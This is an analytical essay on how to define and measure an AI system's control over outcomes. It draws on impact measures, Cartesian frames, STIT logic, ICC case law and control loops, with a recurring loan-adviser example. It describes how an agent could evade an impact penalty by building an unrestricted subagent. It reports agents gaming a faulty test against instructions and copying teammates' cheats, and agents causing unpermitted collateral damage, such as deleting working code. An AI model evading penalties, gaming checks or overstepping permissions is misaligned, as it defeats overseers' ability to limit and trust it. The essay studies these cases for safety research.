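Even a measure that handles people perfectly can fail if the agent can build another agent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes how this happens under the stepwise baseline, where an agent is not penalized for doing nothing. The agent can build a second robot, start it, and then do nothing forever while the second robot acts without restriction.

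Building the robot must also incur no penalty. The agent can ensure this by programming the robot to preserve the agent's ability to earn the auxiliary reward as long as the agent pursues that reward, and otherwise to act without restriction. The penalty is calculated as if the agent pursues the auxiliary reward, so it detects no change in the agent's abilities. The agent actually does something else, which leaves the robot unrestricted.

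The penalty is harder to evade with the inaction baseline. An agent that gives its only legs to the robot can no longer reach places it could have reached, and it is penalized for this loss unless the robot still takes its orders. But it can often gain power through a robot it builds without incurring a penalty, provided it gives up some control over the robot. If the robot obeyed every command, whatever the robot could do would count as something the agent could do, and the agent would be penalized for it. Even without a robot, an agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own future actions.

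An agent that has arranged everything in advance and then given up command may have settled the outcome more thoroughly than one that keeps giving orders. This is awkward for any definition of control based only on what an agent can still command.

A critic compared the loophole to the question of who is responsible when a couple's child breaks a vase. Turner replied that responsibility is a red herring in impact measurement. On his view, impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals, and a designer who prevents an agent from gaining or destroying that ability doesn't need to decide who is responsible. This is a reasonable position for someone trying to limit powerful agents, but it doesn't remove the loophole, because the designer still has to decide whose abilities to count. It also doesn't help OQ, the woman whose bank refused her a loan after a poor credit score, since she wanted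 to know who had made the decision.

### Measuring against permission

The older impact measures are hard to apply to language-model agents that handle email or write software. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that these measures require the state of the environment to be observable, but advanced agents can work in open-ended settings that nobody can fully observe. Some recent work instead uses what the user authorised as the baseline.

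*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark lists the changes the user permitted, and any other change counts as collateral damage, apart from minor bookkeeping. An agent that cancels one meeting as requested, and also the rest of the series, has completed its task and caused damage. The models caused damage in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. (Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the rates may be out of date.)

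These figures depend on the chosen rule about permission. In some tasks the request is ambiguous, as when a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email and two emails fit. Under the benchmark's rule, the agent may not change anything until it has asked which one, so forwarding either email counts as damage, even if it is the one the user wanted. Models broke this rule in 38.8 percent of the ambiguous tasks. If only changes visible to outsiders count, the overall damage rate for the same runs falls from 15.2 to 7.6 percent. Three human annotators mostly agreed with the benchmark's judgments, but they thought a question was necessary in only 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they reviewed.

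The choice of alternative can also affect how we judge failures reported by programmers. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a coding assistant that deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 lines that didn't work. That is a loss compared with the starting state, inaction or the user's instructions. Another agent wasted $2,400 over six months by setting up an enterprise-grade database for 35 megabytes of data. Compared with inaction, the user gained a database and lost some money. Calling the money wasted requires a comparison with a sensible engineer, who would have chosen a cheaper plan.

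### Failing to act

A lifeguard on duty and a passing stranger both see a swimmer drowning near a pier, and neither tries to save her. She would have lived if either had acted, so their omissions make the same difference to the outcome. But only the lifeguard had a duty to rescue her, and English law would generally hold only the lifeguard responsible for her death.

The court uses the duty to decide which alternative to consider. It must then determine what would have happened if the defendant had fulfilled that duty, and the prosecution can fail at this step. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses *R v Broughton*, in which a man had brought drugs to a festival for his girlfriend and failed for hours to get effective help when she became seriously ill. A medical expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at about 90 percent. The Court of Appeal overturned his manslaughter conviction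 because that estimate left a realistic possibility that she would have died anyway. Germany's Federal Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1987 in the case of a husband who had not called an ambulance for his injured wife.

A draft criminal code for England, published in 1989, would have required less. It said that people cause a result if they fail to do something that "might" have prevented it and that they had a duty to do. The legal scholar Glanville Williams called this preposterous. A court could convict a parent who neglected a sick child merely because treatment might have worked, but prosecutors would have to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt against a parent who struck the child. His objection is convincing if the duty is used to select the alternative, because a duty to act is no evidence that acting would have succeeded.

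Impact measures with a stepwise inaction baseline never penalize an AI for doing nothing, even when it has a duty to act. Turner and colleagues list this as an advantage, and for a cleaning robot it usually is one. But a robot lifeguard that watched a swimmer drown would also incur no penalty. Similarly, the loan adviser's silence has no effect on the chance of refusal when compared with inaction. Compared with recommending approval, its silence raises that chance from 0.05 to 0.40. Whether this increase should count against the adviser depends on whether the bank installed it to identify applicants whom officers would wrongly refuse.

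### Whether a baseline needs a norm

Anyone can calculate an effect against a stated baseline without deciding what the AI ought to have done. But using a single number to represent harm or blame requires that decision. Lindner and colleagues need a safe policy, the office benchmark needs a list of permissions, and a court dealing with an omission needs a duty. Norms may also influence everyday judgments about causes, but these baselines would depend on norms either way. A designer who chooses inaction as the baseline because it seems neutral has still decided that the AI does no harm and deserves no blame when it stays silent or does nothing.

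Control may depend less on norms, because one can compare the AI's available actions with one another without using a default. The loan adviser can move the chance of refusal anywhere from 0.05 to 0.90 by choosing what to recommend. An adviser that could only recommend refusal or stay silent would have a range of 0.40 to 0.90. Finding the range requires a list of what the system can do, which is a fact about the software and the bank's procedures. The range is the same whichever recommendation the AI makes, so it measures how much depends on the AI's choice, not what that choice did to a particular applicant.

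## The power to bring an outcome about and to prevent it

The range of results open to the loan adviser suggests that an agent controls an outcome if it has one option that brings the outcome about and another that prevents it. A driver has this two-way power over whether her car turns left. A passenger who can reach only the handbrake has half of it, since he can prevent the turn by stopping the car but can't make the car turn.

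The definition depends on an agent's options rather than its actions, which gives it an advantage over measures of contribution. It distinguishes a voter who knowingly breaks a tie, and can secure either result, from one whose sealed ballot turns out to be decisive, although both have the same degree of responsibility.

### Ensuring and preventing

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this idea exact in *Cartesian Frames* (2020). A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the possible states of its environment, including other people's choices. Each cell is the world that results from that option and that state. In Garrabrant's example, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

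| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **Leave it** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

Let *S* be a set of worlds, such as the two in which the agent has an umbrella. Let *a·e* be the world that results from option *a* and environment *e*.

- The agent can **ensure** *S* if it has an option *a* such that *a·e* is in *S* for every *e*.
- The agent can **prevent** *S* if it has an option *a* such that *a·e* is outside *S* for every *e*.
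- The agent **controls** *S* if it can do both.

In the table, this means that one row lies entirely inside *S* and another entirely outside it. The agent therefore controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains. If it can see the weather before choosing, it gains two more options: taking the umbrella only in rain and taking it only in sun. It then also controls whether having the umbrella matches the weather.

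The condition "for every *e*" is strict. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent can no longer ensure that it has an umbrella, because in that column there is no agent to carry one. It now controls nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accepts this result and offers a remedy, an operation called "assume" that deletes columns. We can then say that the agent has control on the assumption that no meteor strikes. This is sensible, but it requires someone to choose which columns to delete.

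### Which officers belong in the table

If the AI adviser can recommend only refusal or approval, the 100 loan officers fall into three groups.

| | 5 officers | 85 officers | 10 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommend refusal** | refusal | refusal | approval |
| **Recommend approval** | refusal | approval | approval |

Each row contains both approvals and refusals, so the AI doesn't control the decision. One officer who always approves and one who always refuses would be enough to produce this result. But if the officer accepts every recommendation, the table has only the middle column, and the AI does control the decision. The but-for test barely distinguished these two cases.

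The accepting officer still has the authority to override the AI. If the columns list everything she could do, overriding is among them and the AI loses control, but overriding doesn't appear if they list only what she will do. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a later paper for philosophers, assumes that an agent can freely choose among its acts. It quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's description of an act as something "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". The officer could override the AI if she pleased, so treating her as the framework treats the agent would mean including a column for overriding.

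The AI and the officer can't both have control. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) points out that an environment can never prevent what the agent can ensure. A row wholly inside *S* and a column wholly outside it would share a cell, and that cell would have to be both inside and outside *S*. If the table includes every way the officer could respond, she has control and the AI has none, because she can approve or refuse whatever it recommends. The AI has control instead if the table includes only her habit of accepting its recommendations.

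A good reason to leave out the extra columns is that an applicant gains nothing from authority the officer never uses. But leaving them out treats a careless officer like one whom the bank has forbidden to disagree, even though the careless officer could start disagreeing tomorrow. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review avoids the choice because it covers both the reviewer's authority and her habits.

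An AI can gain control over a decision by choosing which officer makes it, even if it would have no control with either officer alone. Suppose one officer always refuses when told to, but sometimes refuses even when told to approve. With this officer, the AI can guarantee a refusal but not an approval. A second officer always approves when told to, but sometimes approves even when told to refuse, so the AI can guarantee only an approval. If the AI decides which officer gets the file, it can guarantee either outcome. Garrabrant first claimed that an agent choosing between two situations controls only what it controls in one or the other, but he deleted the claim after a reader, Ramana Kumar, posted a counterexample of this kind. If the bank chooses the officer instead, the AI controls only what it could control with both officers, which here is nothing. An auditor who tested the AI with each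 officer separately would miss the control it gets from assigning files.

### Seeing to it that something happens

Philosophers have studied a related idea in STIT logic, which takes its name from the phrase "sees to it that". At any moment several futures are open, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that* distinguishes two main operators:

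- **Chellas STIT:** agent *i* sees to it that φ if φ is true in every future that *i*'s present choice leaves open, whatever others choose.
- **Deliberative STIT:** the same, with the further condition that φ was not already inevitable.

Suppose the bank's software automatically rejects applicants under 18, and the AI recommends refusing a 17-year-old. She won't get a loan whatever the AI or anyone else in the building does. On the Chellas definition, they all therefore see to it that she gets no loan, while on the deliberative definition none of them does.

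Deliberative STIT is weaker than two-way power. It requires that the outcome might not have happened, but it doesn't require an option that guarantees its absence. In the bank with two parallel fraud checks, a flag from the AI blocks the loan whatever the human examiner does. By flagging an application, the AI deliberatively sees to it that the applicant gets no loan. But it can't guarantee her a loan by staying silent, because the examiner may flag the application too. Two-way power requires two possible acts:

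Control of φ = ◇[*i* dstit] φ and ◇[*i* dstit] not-φ

Here "dstit" is the deliberative operator, and ◇ means that the agent has some option that would make what follows true. The AI fraud check meets only one of the two conditions. It can block a loan, and this one-way power is a veto. A veto can matter as much as control, because blocking the loan is enough to harm an applicant who has been wrongly flagged.

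Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor (2016) extended STIT logic to cases in which one agent acts on another's choice. Their formulas, leaving out the notation for time, are roughly these:

- **Influence:** [*i* stit] (if *j* chooses rationally, then [*j* dstit] φ)
- **Control:** ◇ (*i* influences *j* to bring about φ)

Influence in Lorini and Sartor's sense requires much more than some causal effect. Agent *i* must guarantee that *j*, choosing rationally given *j*'s own preferences, will bring about φ. If an officer cares only about her bonus and would lose it by approving a loan against the AI's advice, the AI influences her by recommending refusal. A weather app that persuades a few more people to carry umbrellas does not influence anyone in this sense.

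They define control as the capacity to exert this influence, whether or not the agent uses it. The capacity is one-way, because an AI that can get the officer to refuse may be unable to get her to approve. The condition that *j* is rational has much the same effect as Garrabrant's "assume", since it deletes the columns in which the officer acts against her own preferences. The condition makes guarantees possible in cases involving people, but it also makes the result depend on what the officer wants, so the AI could lose its control if the bank changed how it pays bonuses.

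### Where to set a threshold

Few agents can guarantee anything, even with simple machines, so a looser definition allows for some failures. An agent controls an outcome at threshold *t* if one of its options makes the probability of the outcome at least *t* and another makes the probability of its absence at least *t*. The adviser can produce a refusal with probability 0.90 and an approval with probability 0.95. It therefore has control at a threshold of 0.90 but not at 0.95, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

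The civil standard of proof concerns how sure a court must be, not how much power someone had, so it is not a reason to set the threshold at 0.50. For example, a court could be 99 percent sure that an adviser gets its way six times in ten.

Higher stakes may justify a higher threshold for control. Nobody would say that engineers had a nuclear reactor under control if their attempts to shut it down failed one time in ten, but a sales manager with the same success rate might reasonably claim to control a customer's order. On this view, whether somebody has control depends partly on how bad a failure would be and how much risk is acceptable.

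A better standard is how reliably the formal decision-maker's choice takes effect. Suppose that when an officer clicks "refuse", the bank's software carries out the decision 999 times in 1,000. An AI could then count as controlling refusals if its recommendations to refuse led to refusals about as reliably as the officer's click does, and likewise for approvals. An adviser whose recommendations the officer always accepts meets this standard, but an ordinary adviser falls well short of it. The comparison is still approximate, but it depends on a fact about the bank rather than on an arbitrary number.

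Sometimes no threshold is needed. If every officer's response is fixed and advice never backfires, the AI has complete two-way power over 85 of the 100 officers and none over the other 15. Reporting that the AI controls 85 percent of these decisions would then be clearer than arguing about whether 0.90 is enough. But the same probabilities would arise if every officer were equally unpredictable, and the AI would then have incomplete power over all of them. A bank could distinguish the two cases by showing each officer similar files at different times.

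### Control over the crime

Judges at the International Criminal Court decide who committed a crime by considering who had power over the outcome. Criminal lawyers distinguish the principal, who commits the crime, from the accessory, who helps or encourages the principal. This distinction is difficult to draw in mass atrocities because the people who plan them are often far from the killing. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, a person can commit a crime alone, "jointly with another or through another person". Separate clauses cover people who order, induce or assist a crime, or contribute to one committed by a group.

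The court took its dividing line from Claus Roxin, a German legal scholar. Morrison (2021), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Howard Morrison*, summarises Roxin's view that the principal is whoever dominates the act. A person can dominate an act by carrying it out, sharing it with others, or acting through somebody else. German law had traditionally accepted the third route only if the person who physically acted was innocent of the crime. Roxin extended it to leaders of organisations whose members are fully guilty. The organisation must operate outside the law and have a tight hierarchy and plenty of interchangeable members. If one subordinate refuses to shoot, another will take his place, so the leader can be certain that somebody will carry out the order.

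This is ensuring, in Garrabrant's sense. Any one subordinate can refuse, but the table has no column in which all of them do.

A bank could accidentally create a weaker version of the same effect by requiring two officers to approve every loan as a safeguard. If both see the AI's advice and decide independently, adding the second officer increases the AI's power to block loans. A recommendation to refuse now leads to a refusal with probability 0.99 instead of 0.90, because either officer can block the loan. A recommendation to approve leads to an approval with probability of about 0.90 instead of 0.95, because both officers must agree.

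In its first trial, the ICC convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, in 2012 of conscripting and enlisting children under 15 and using them in fighting. For a crime committed jointly, the majority required a common plan and an "essential contribution" to it by the accused, according to Opinio Juris' *Lubanga Decision Roundtable* (2012). *Assessing the Control-Theory* (2013) quotes the reasoning of the judges who confirmed the charges in 2007: no participant has overall control, because they all depend on one another, but they share control because each could frustrate the crime by not doing his part.

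Suppose one of three robbers knows the combination to a safe, another can disable the alarm and the third can drive. Each can prevent the robbery but can't ensure it alone. Together they can do both. The judges thus treated having only one of these powers as control, as long as the person belonged to a group that had both.

By this reasoning, the AI and the examiner in the fraud-check example share control over a loan the bank makes, because each could have stopped it. But if both flag the application, neither controls the refusal, because the bank would still have refused if only one of them had withdrawn its flag. This difference is acceptable in a criminal court, which is concerned with only one outcome, the crime. The reasoning suits lending less well, because wrongly refusing a loan also does harm.

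### What the judges disputed

Adrian Fulford, who presided over Lubanga's trial, argued in his *Separate Opinion of Judge Adrian Fulford* (2012) that the court should never have adopted the essential-contribution test, though he applied it because both sides had prepared their cases around it. So many people take part in a mass crime that a judge can only guess whether it would have happened without a particular defendant. (Redundant causes create the same problem for the but-for test.) Fulford would have required only coordination between the participants, the necessary intent and knowledge, and a causal link between the defendant's contribution and the crime.

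His objection is strongest when judges ask the question after the event. Fulford notes that Roxin himself accepted that nobody can determine afterwards whether a contribution was essential. *Assessing the Control-Theory* points out that Roxin required a contribution to be substantial when judged in advance, in light of the plan, and that it need not have caused the offence as a whole.

The same article discusses a gang leader who is in contact by mobile phone with robbers inside a bank. On Roxin's approach, he might be a joint perpetrator if he can decide to abandon the robbery when they report an unexpected obstacle. Otherwise, he would usually count as having ordered or induced it. This is a good test of power because it depends on whether the leader had an option during the robbery. A court would still have to judge whether the robbers would have obeyed him, but it wouldn't have to imagine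 a robbery without him.

The example also shows that someone can prevent an outcome either by withdrawing their contribution or by acting against the outcome. A leader may be able to stop the crime by staying and ordering a retreat, even if dropping out would change nothing. Similarly, the loan adviser prevents far more refusals by recommending approval than by staying silent. A test that considers only withdrawal therefore underestimates the power to prevent an outcome.

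Fulford also questioned why the court needed such a sharp line. In Germany, the category of a conviction determines the range of sentences, so judges have to separate principals from accessories, but ICC judges can impose whatever sentence fits the gravity of the crime and the circumstances of the convicted person.

The *Concurring Opinion of Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert* (2012) agrees with much of this. She wrote it when the court acquitted Mathieu Ngudjolo, another Congolese militia leader. But she considered a causal link alone too loose a test, because it can reach people very far from a crime. She proposed that joint perpetrators must contribute directly to carrying out the crime. Under this test, buying a gun is not part of killing someone, even if the killer could not have killed without it. Planning a bombing raid can be part of the crime, because a squadron can't carry one out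 without coordination. She conceded that nobody can define a direct contribution in the abstract.

Van den Wyngaert also objected to treating control over an organisation as control over its members. Earlier decisions had required "almost automatic compliance" with the leader's orders. In her view, a person who commits a crime through someone else must subjugate that individual's will, and organisational discipline is only evidence of that subjugation. The accepting loan officer complies with the AI automatically, but nothing has subjugated her will, and she may trust the software or want to finish early. Van den Wyngaert's standard is suitable for convicting someone of another person's crime, but it is too narrow as a general account of control, because the applicant's loan depends on the AI's recommendation to the same extent whether the officer complies out of fear or laziness.

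Prosecutors originally charged Germain Katanga together with Ngudjolo. In November 2012 the trial judges announced that they might consider a different form of responsibility for Katanga, and in 2014 they convicted him as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons and other support, but the judges weren't satisfied that he had the power to make the militia's commanders and fighters carry out his orders. They still used control to distinguish principals from accessories, but they did not claim that principals are always more blameworthy. This revision improves the theory, because someone who supplies the weapons for a massacre can deserve a longer sentence than one of the gunmen without having had more control over the massacre.

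### The Ntaganda appeal and fair labelling

Bosco Ntaganda was deputy chief of staff of a Congolese militia. His trial judges held that he and his associates controlled the people who carried out the crimes so completely that those people's will "becomes irrelevant". The judges also required that his own contribution be essential, so that he had the power to prevent the crimes. The Appeals Chamber upheld his convictions in 2021. Judge Morrison agreed that he was guilty but doubted that the facts met this standard.

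The facts give Morrison considerable support. The militia had attacked the town of Mongbwalu together with civilians from the Hema ethnic group, whom one witness called "very badly organised and disorderly". The trial judges attributed the civilians' crimes to Ntaganda on the ground that they followed orders from the militia. But several days after taking the town, the militia ordered an end to the looting and killing, and both continued. This is direct evidence that the militia lacked the power to prevent these crimes, at least by then.

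Ntaganda's superior commanded a second operation. Ntaganda had built up the force and devised the tactic that won Mongbwalu, which made the later operation possible. He also attended two planning meetings and monitored events by radio. When he heard that a commander had refused to join an assault, he insisted that no commander could refuse an order. These actions went beyond general support, but it is doubtful that he could have stopped an operation his superior was leading.

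The appeal judges accepted a contribution if, without it, the crime could not have happened or "would have been committed in a significantly different way". The second condition sets a much lower standard, because a person can change how a crime happens without having any power to prevent it. For example, an aide who picks the road an army takes can significantly alter an attack. An AI that drafts a refusal letter might also qualify, if the wording mattered enough.

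A deeper problem, which Morrison identified, is that commanders in organisations are often as replaceable as the soldiers under them. A commander can ensure that a crime happens because another soldier will commit it if one refuses, but he can't prevent it by withdrawing if another commander would take over. Roxin answers that people remain responsible even if someone else would have taken their place. This is convincing about guilt, but a court that accepts it can't also treat the power to prevent the crime as essential to control.

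Defenders of the theory appeal to fair labelling, the principle that a conviction should accurately describe what the person did. It would be misleading to record the person who planned a massacre as someone who merely helped. *Assessing the Control-Theory* also argues that judges still have to define the treaty's categories even if they overlap. It reports that German courts have traditionally relied heavily on whether a participant had the mind of a perpetrator or of a mere associate, which left trial judges with practically unreviewable discretion. The control theory at least directs judges' attention to what participants could do.

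Van den Wyngaert accepted the principle of fair labelling, but she denied that calling somebody an accessory makes the crime less serious. After the Second World War, a British military court convicted two suppliers of the poison gas used in concentration camps as accessories and sentenced them to death. Morrison argued that the theory doesn't produce accurate labels, because the court has placed the leaders of loose networks, mid-level commanders and gunmen in the same category. He suspected that judges were choosing the label by how blameworthy the defendant seemed. If he is right, the convictions are weak evidence of who had control. The theory's requirement that the defendant actually had the power is still useful, and the best evidence of that power is what happened when someone gave an order to stop.

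### Effective and overall control

International lawyers face a similar question when a state supports an armed group in another country. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and arming the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. To be responsible for their violations of the law, it would have needed effective control of the particular operations in which the violations occurred.

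The appeal judges in *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999), at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, rejected this standard for organised armed groups and held that overall control is enough. The state must help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, as well as funding or equipping the group, but need not direct each operation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept to the effective control standard when deciding whether Serbia was responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica.

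The two standards concern control over different things. A state can shape an armed group's general conduct and still be unable to prevent a particular killing. Similarly, an AI system that sets a bank's lending criteria and ranks loan officers by how closely they follow those criteria might have overall control of lending. It could still never see a particular application that an officer refuses, and have no way to get it approved.

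## Steering towards a goal when conditions change

An agent can have the power to move an outcome in either direction and still not control it in the everyday sense. For example, a thermostat might switch at random between a heater and an air conditioner that are strong enough for any weather. It can make the room warm or cold, and it changes the temperature all day. Few people would say it controls the temperature, because it doesn't steer towards any particular one. A working thermostat with the same equipment does control the temperature. This suggests defining control as directed influence, meaning influence that moves an outcome towards a goal.

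The political philosopher Philip Pettit uses a definition of this kind in *Democratic control* (2013), where he argues that people control their state only if they have influence over it and that influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, recounts Pettit's best-known example. A man who causes chaos by standing in an intersection and waving his hands influences the traffic without controlling it. A police officer who does the same controls the traffic, because the officer's signals impose a pattern on it. According to a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the drivers must also recognise the signals as having meaning and authority. Similarly, an AI adviser's memo can direct a loan officer only if she treats it as advice.

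A regular pattern isn't enough, however, because the outcome can shift in the wrong direction. Ingham shows this with two citizens and three policies, *x*, *y* and *z*. The government likes *z* best, then *x*, then *y*, but it may choose only a policy that satisfies every norm the citizens share. At first they share a norm that rules out *z*, so the government chooses *x*. The second citizen disapproves, since she also holds a norm that permits only *y*. She then drops both norms and adopts one that permits only *x*. The citizens no longer share a norm against *z*, so the government switches to *z*. Her change of mind made the government abandon *x* just as she came to support it. Ingham proves that in Pettit's model of democracy the government must sometimes respond in this perverse way, unless one citizen's attitudes alone determine its policy.

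If a loan officer always does the opposite of what an AI recommends, the AI's advice settles every application, so the AI controls them all on the definition of control as two-way power. But if its designers built it to obtain refusals and it keeps recommending refusal, every application is approved. It has directed influence only if it learns to recommend approval instead.

### Success that can be repeated

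One success is weak evidence of direction. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings as hard as he can and hits a home run. Frankie intended a home run and caused one, but if the ball had arrived an inch higher or slightly faster, he would probably have missed. According to Shepherd, agents have control when they can repeatedly carry out a plan even as circumstances vary. He measures it as a success rate:

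Degree of control over a goal = successes ÷ number of circumstances considered

A plan that includes the goal must help produce the agent's behaviour in each of those circumstances. Shepherd's example is a darts player, Bill, who aims at the bullseye 100 times. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and lands within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is therefore 0.11 for hitting the bullseye and 0.82 for getting within five inches.

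The result depends on which circumstances go into the set. Shepherd asks for enough of them that adding more would hardly change the rate, and for a clear statement of what varies and what stays fixed. For example, suppose some officers in the loan example turn sceptical after reading about the AI's mistakes. If the AI sends them the same memo, the probability that they refuse after a "refuse" recommendation falls from 0.90 to 0.60. If a different adviser rewrites its reasons to answer their doubts, the probability recovers to 0.88.

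| Sceptical officers | Adviser that repeats itself | Adviser that rewrites its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.88 |

An auditor who tested both advisers only with trusting officers would find no difference between them. Shepherd denies that any single set of circumstances gives an agent's true level of control. If an agent scored 0.8 on one set, 0.7 on another and 0.26 on a third, he would report all three scores, because averaging them hides the reasons for the differences. The auditor should also report separate scores, because an average of 0.75 wouldn't show that the first adviser does well with half the officers and badly with the rest.

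A success rate doesn't measure how many of the successes would have happened anyway. An adviser that recommended refusal only for hopeless applicants would succeed almost every time, even if no officer read its memos.

### Sensing, deciding and intervening

Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, but they also require that the goal not be a foregone conclusion. This rules out cases such as humanity adopting the goal that the sun rise tomorrow. Humanity would achieve that goal, but nobody would say it controls the sun.

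To succeed reliably, a system needs a control loop, in which it senses its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses what its intervention changed. The adviser that rewrites its memos has this loop if it learns that an officer has rejected its advice, works out what might persuade her, sends a new memo and checks her next decision. The adviser that repeats itself might be missing any part of the loop. Perhaps nobody tells it what the officers decide, or it has that information but no way to use it.

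A complete loop can still fail if it lacks what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to counteract whatever disturbs the system. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat checks the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in operation, since someone may have set a powerful heater never to run at full power. Similarly, a language model may be able to write a thousand different memos while the bank's software lets it send only one standard form. The bank can therefore limit the adviser's steering without changing the model. It could also try withholding the officers' decisions from the adviser, but this would fail if the adviser could detect their scepticism from their questions.

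On this account, a thermostat isn't in control, because it doesn't set its own goals. The person who chose 20 degrees controls the temperature through it. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI as a setter of goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. For the loan adviser, it seems better to separate steering towards a goal from setting it. If the bank told the software to obtain refusals, the bank may well be in control of them, but the software still steers towards them, and it is just as hard for an applicant to get past as if it had set the goal itself.

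The definition is weakest on reliability. Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine how reliable a system must be, so an adviser could count as regaining control over sceptical officers just because its designer accepts 60 percent reliability. A more informative measure is how much of its lost reliability the system recovers.

### Disturbing the situation

A tester can find out by changing the situation and seeing whether the system compensates:

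1. Choose an outcome the system might be steering towards, such as refusal of a particular kind of application, and measure how often it occurs. Here the probability is 0.90.
2. Introduce a disturbance that should make the outcome less likely. Here the officers become sceptical.
3. Freeze the system's behaviour by sending the old memo again. The probability is now 0.60.
4. Repeat the trial with similar officers, but let the system respond. Calculate how much of the loss it recovers.

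Compensation = (result with the system free − result with it frozen) ÷ (undisturbed result − result with it frozen)

The adviser that repeats itself scores 0 ÷ 0.30 = 0, while the one that rewrites its reasons scores 0.28 ÷ 0.30, or about 93 percent. Without the frozen trial, a tester might credit the AI with a recovery that happened because the officers forgot the news story.

A high score doesn't identify what the system is steering towards. An adviser might rewrite its memo to secure a refusal, or to make sure that the officer understands the applicant's debts. The tester can tell these goals apart, without taking a view on the system's intentions, by introducing a disturbance that affects them differently. If new records show that the applicant has repaid everything, an adviser that steers towards refusals will look for another objection, while one that steers towards accurate decisions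 will change its recommendation.

Ordinary records are a poor substitute for this test because successful steering can hide an influence. Suppose a house loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the air outside.

| Outside temperature | Heater output | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| −5°C | 5 kW | 20°C |
| 5°C | 3 kW | 20°C |
| 15°C | 1 kW | 20°C |

The heater's output varies fivefold while the room stays at 20 degrees, so the two are uncorrelated. Similarly, an analyst could wrongly conclude from the bank's logs that a memo's wording doesn't matter, because officers refuse about nine times in ten whichever memo the rewriting adviser sends. Sending the old memo to a sceptical officer would show that the wording affects the decision.

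The test can also miss a system that would steer but never needs to. If an officer accepts every recommendation, the adviser has nothing to correct, so the tester would have to ask the officer to start disagreeing to see whether the adviser steers.

### Large influence with no evident steering

An AI can strongly influence others and still fail this test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to write code that merely produced the expected answers, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen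 only honest work. That is a much bigger difference than the loan adviser makes by recommending refusal instead of saying nothing.

In many of the experiments, the cheat was a fixed piece of code that Vaid had planted in the record, so it could not respond to the disturbances Vaid introduced by varying the conditions. When Vaid added to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 in 84 to 18. Nothing raised the amount of cheating again in either case. Vaid also tried adding a message in which the cheater recommended its approach to the team, but this made no difference, as 53 agents cheated instead of 54.

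Cheating also spread through larger groups without anyone directing it. Vaid connected 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule.

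These results show that a large effect doesn't require steering. They don't show how a cheater with the goal of spreading its method would behave, because the planted code couldn't pursue a goal. A cheater that answered the warnings, or found a way to get its code marked as accepted again, might produce the same 94 percent and pass the disturbance test. The influence also depended heavily on which model was exposed to it. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

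Vaid's evidence suggests that agents treated the "accepted" label as permission to cheat, although the cheat also showed them a method that worked. If they did see the label as permission, an engineer who decides what the automatic checker accepts can more plausibly be said to control the cheating than the agent that cheated first.

### Robust causes

Some causes produce their effects in varied circumstances without any adjustment. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) begins with Suzy, who shatters a fragile bottle by throwing a large rock at it. This causation is insensitive, or robust, because the bottle would also have shattered on a colder day or with a slightly lighter rock. The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* introduces the idea with a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, who therefore never learn to read.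 Dark skin leads to illiteracy there, but the connection is sensitive because it would disappear if the schools admitted everyone.

Robustness and steering are easy to confuse because both produce reliable results. A robust act works in many circumstances, whereas a steering agent changes its act when the circumstances change. Suzy's rock is a robust cause, but it doesn't steer, because it doesn't correct its course. The adviser that repeats itself is also a robust cause of refusals if all its officers are obedient. The rewriting adviser gets reliable results by choosing a different memo each time, though each memo may be quite sensitive, because wording that persuades one sceptic would annoy another.

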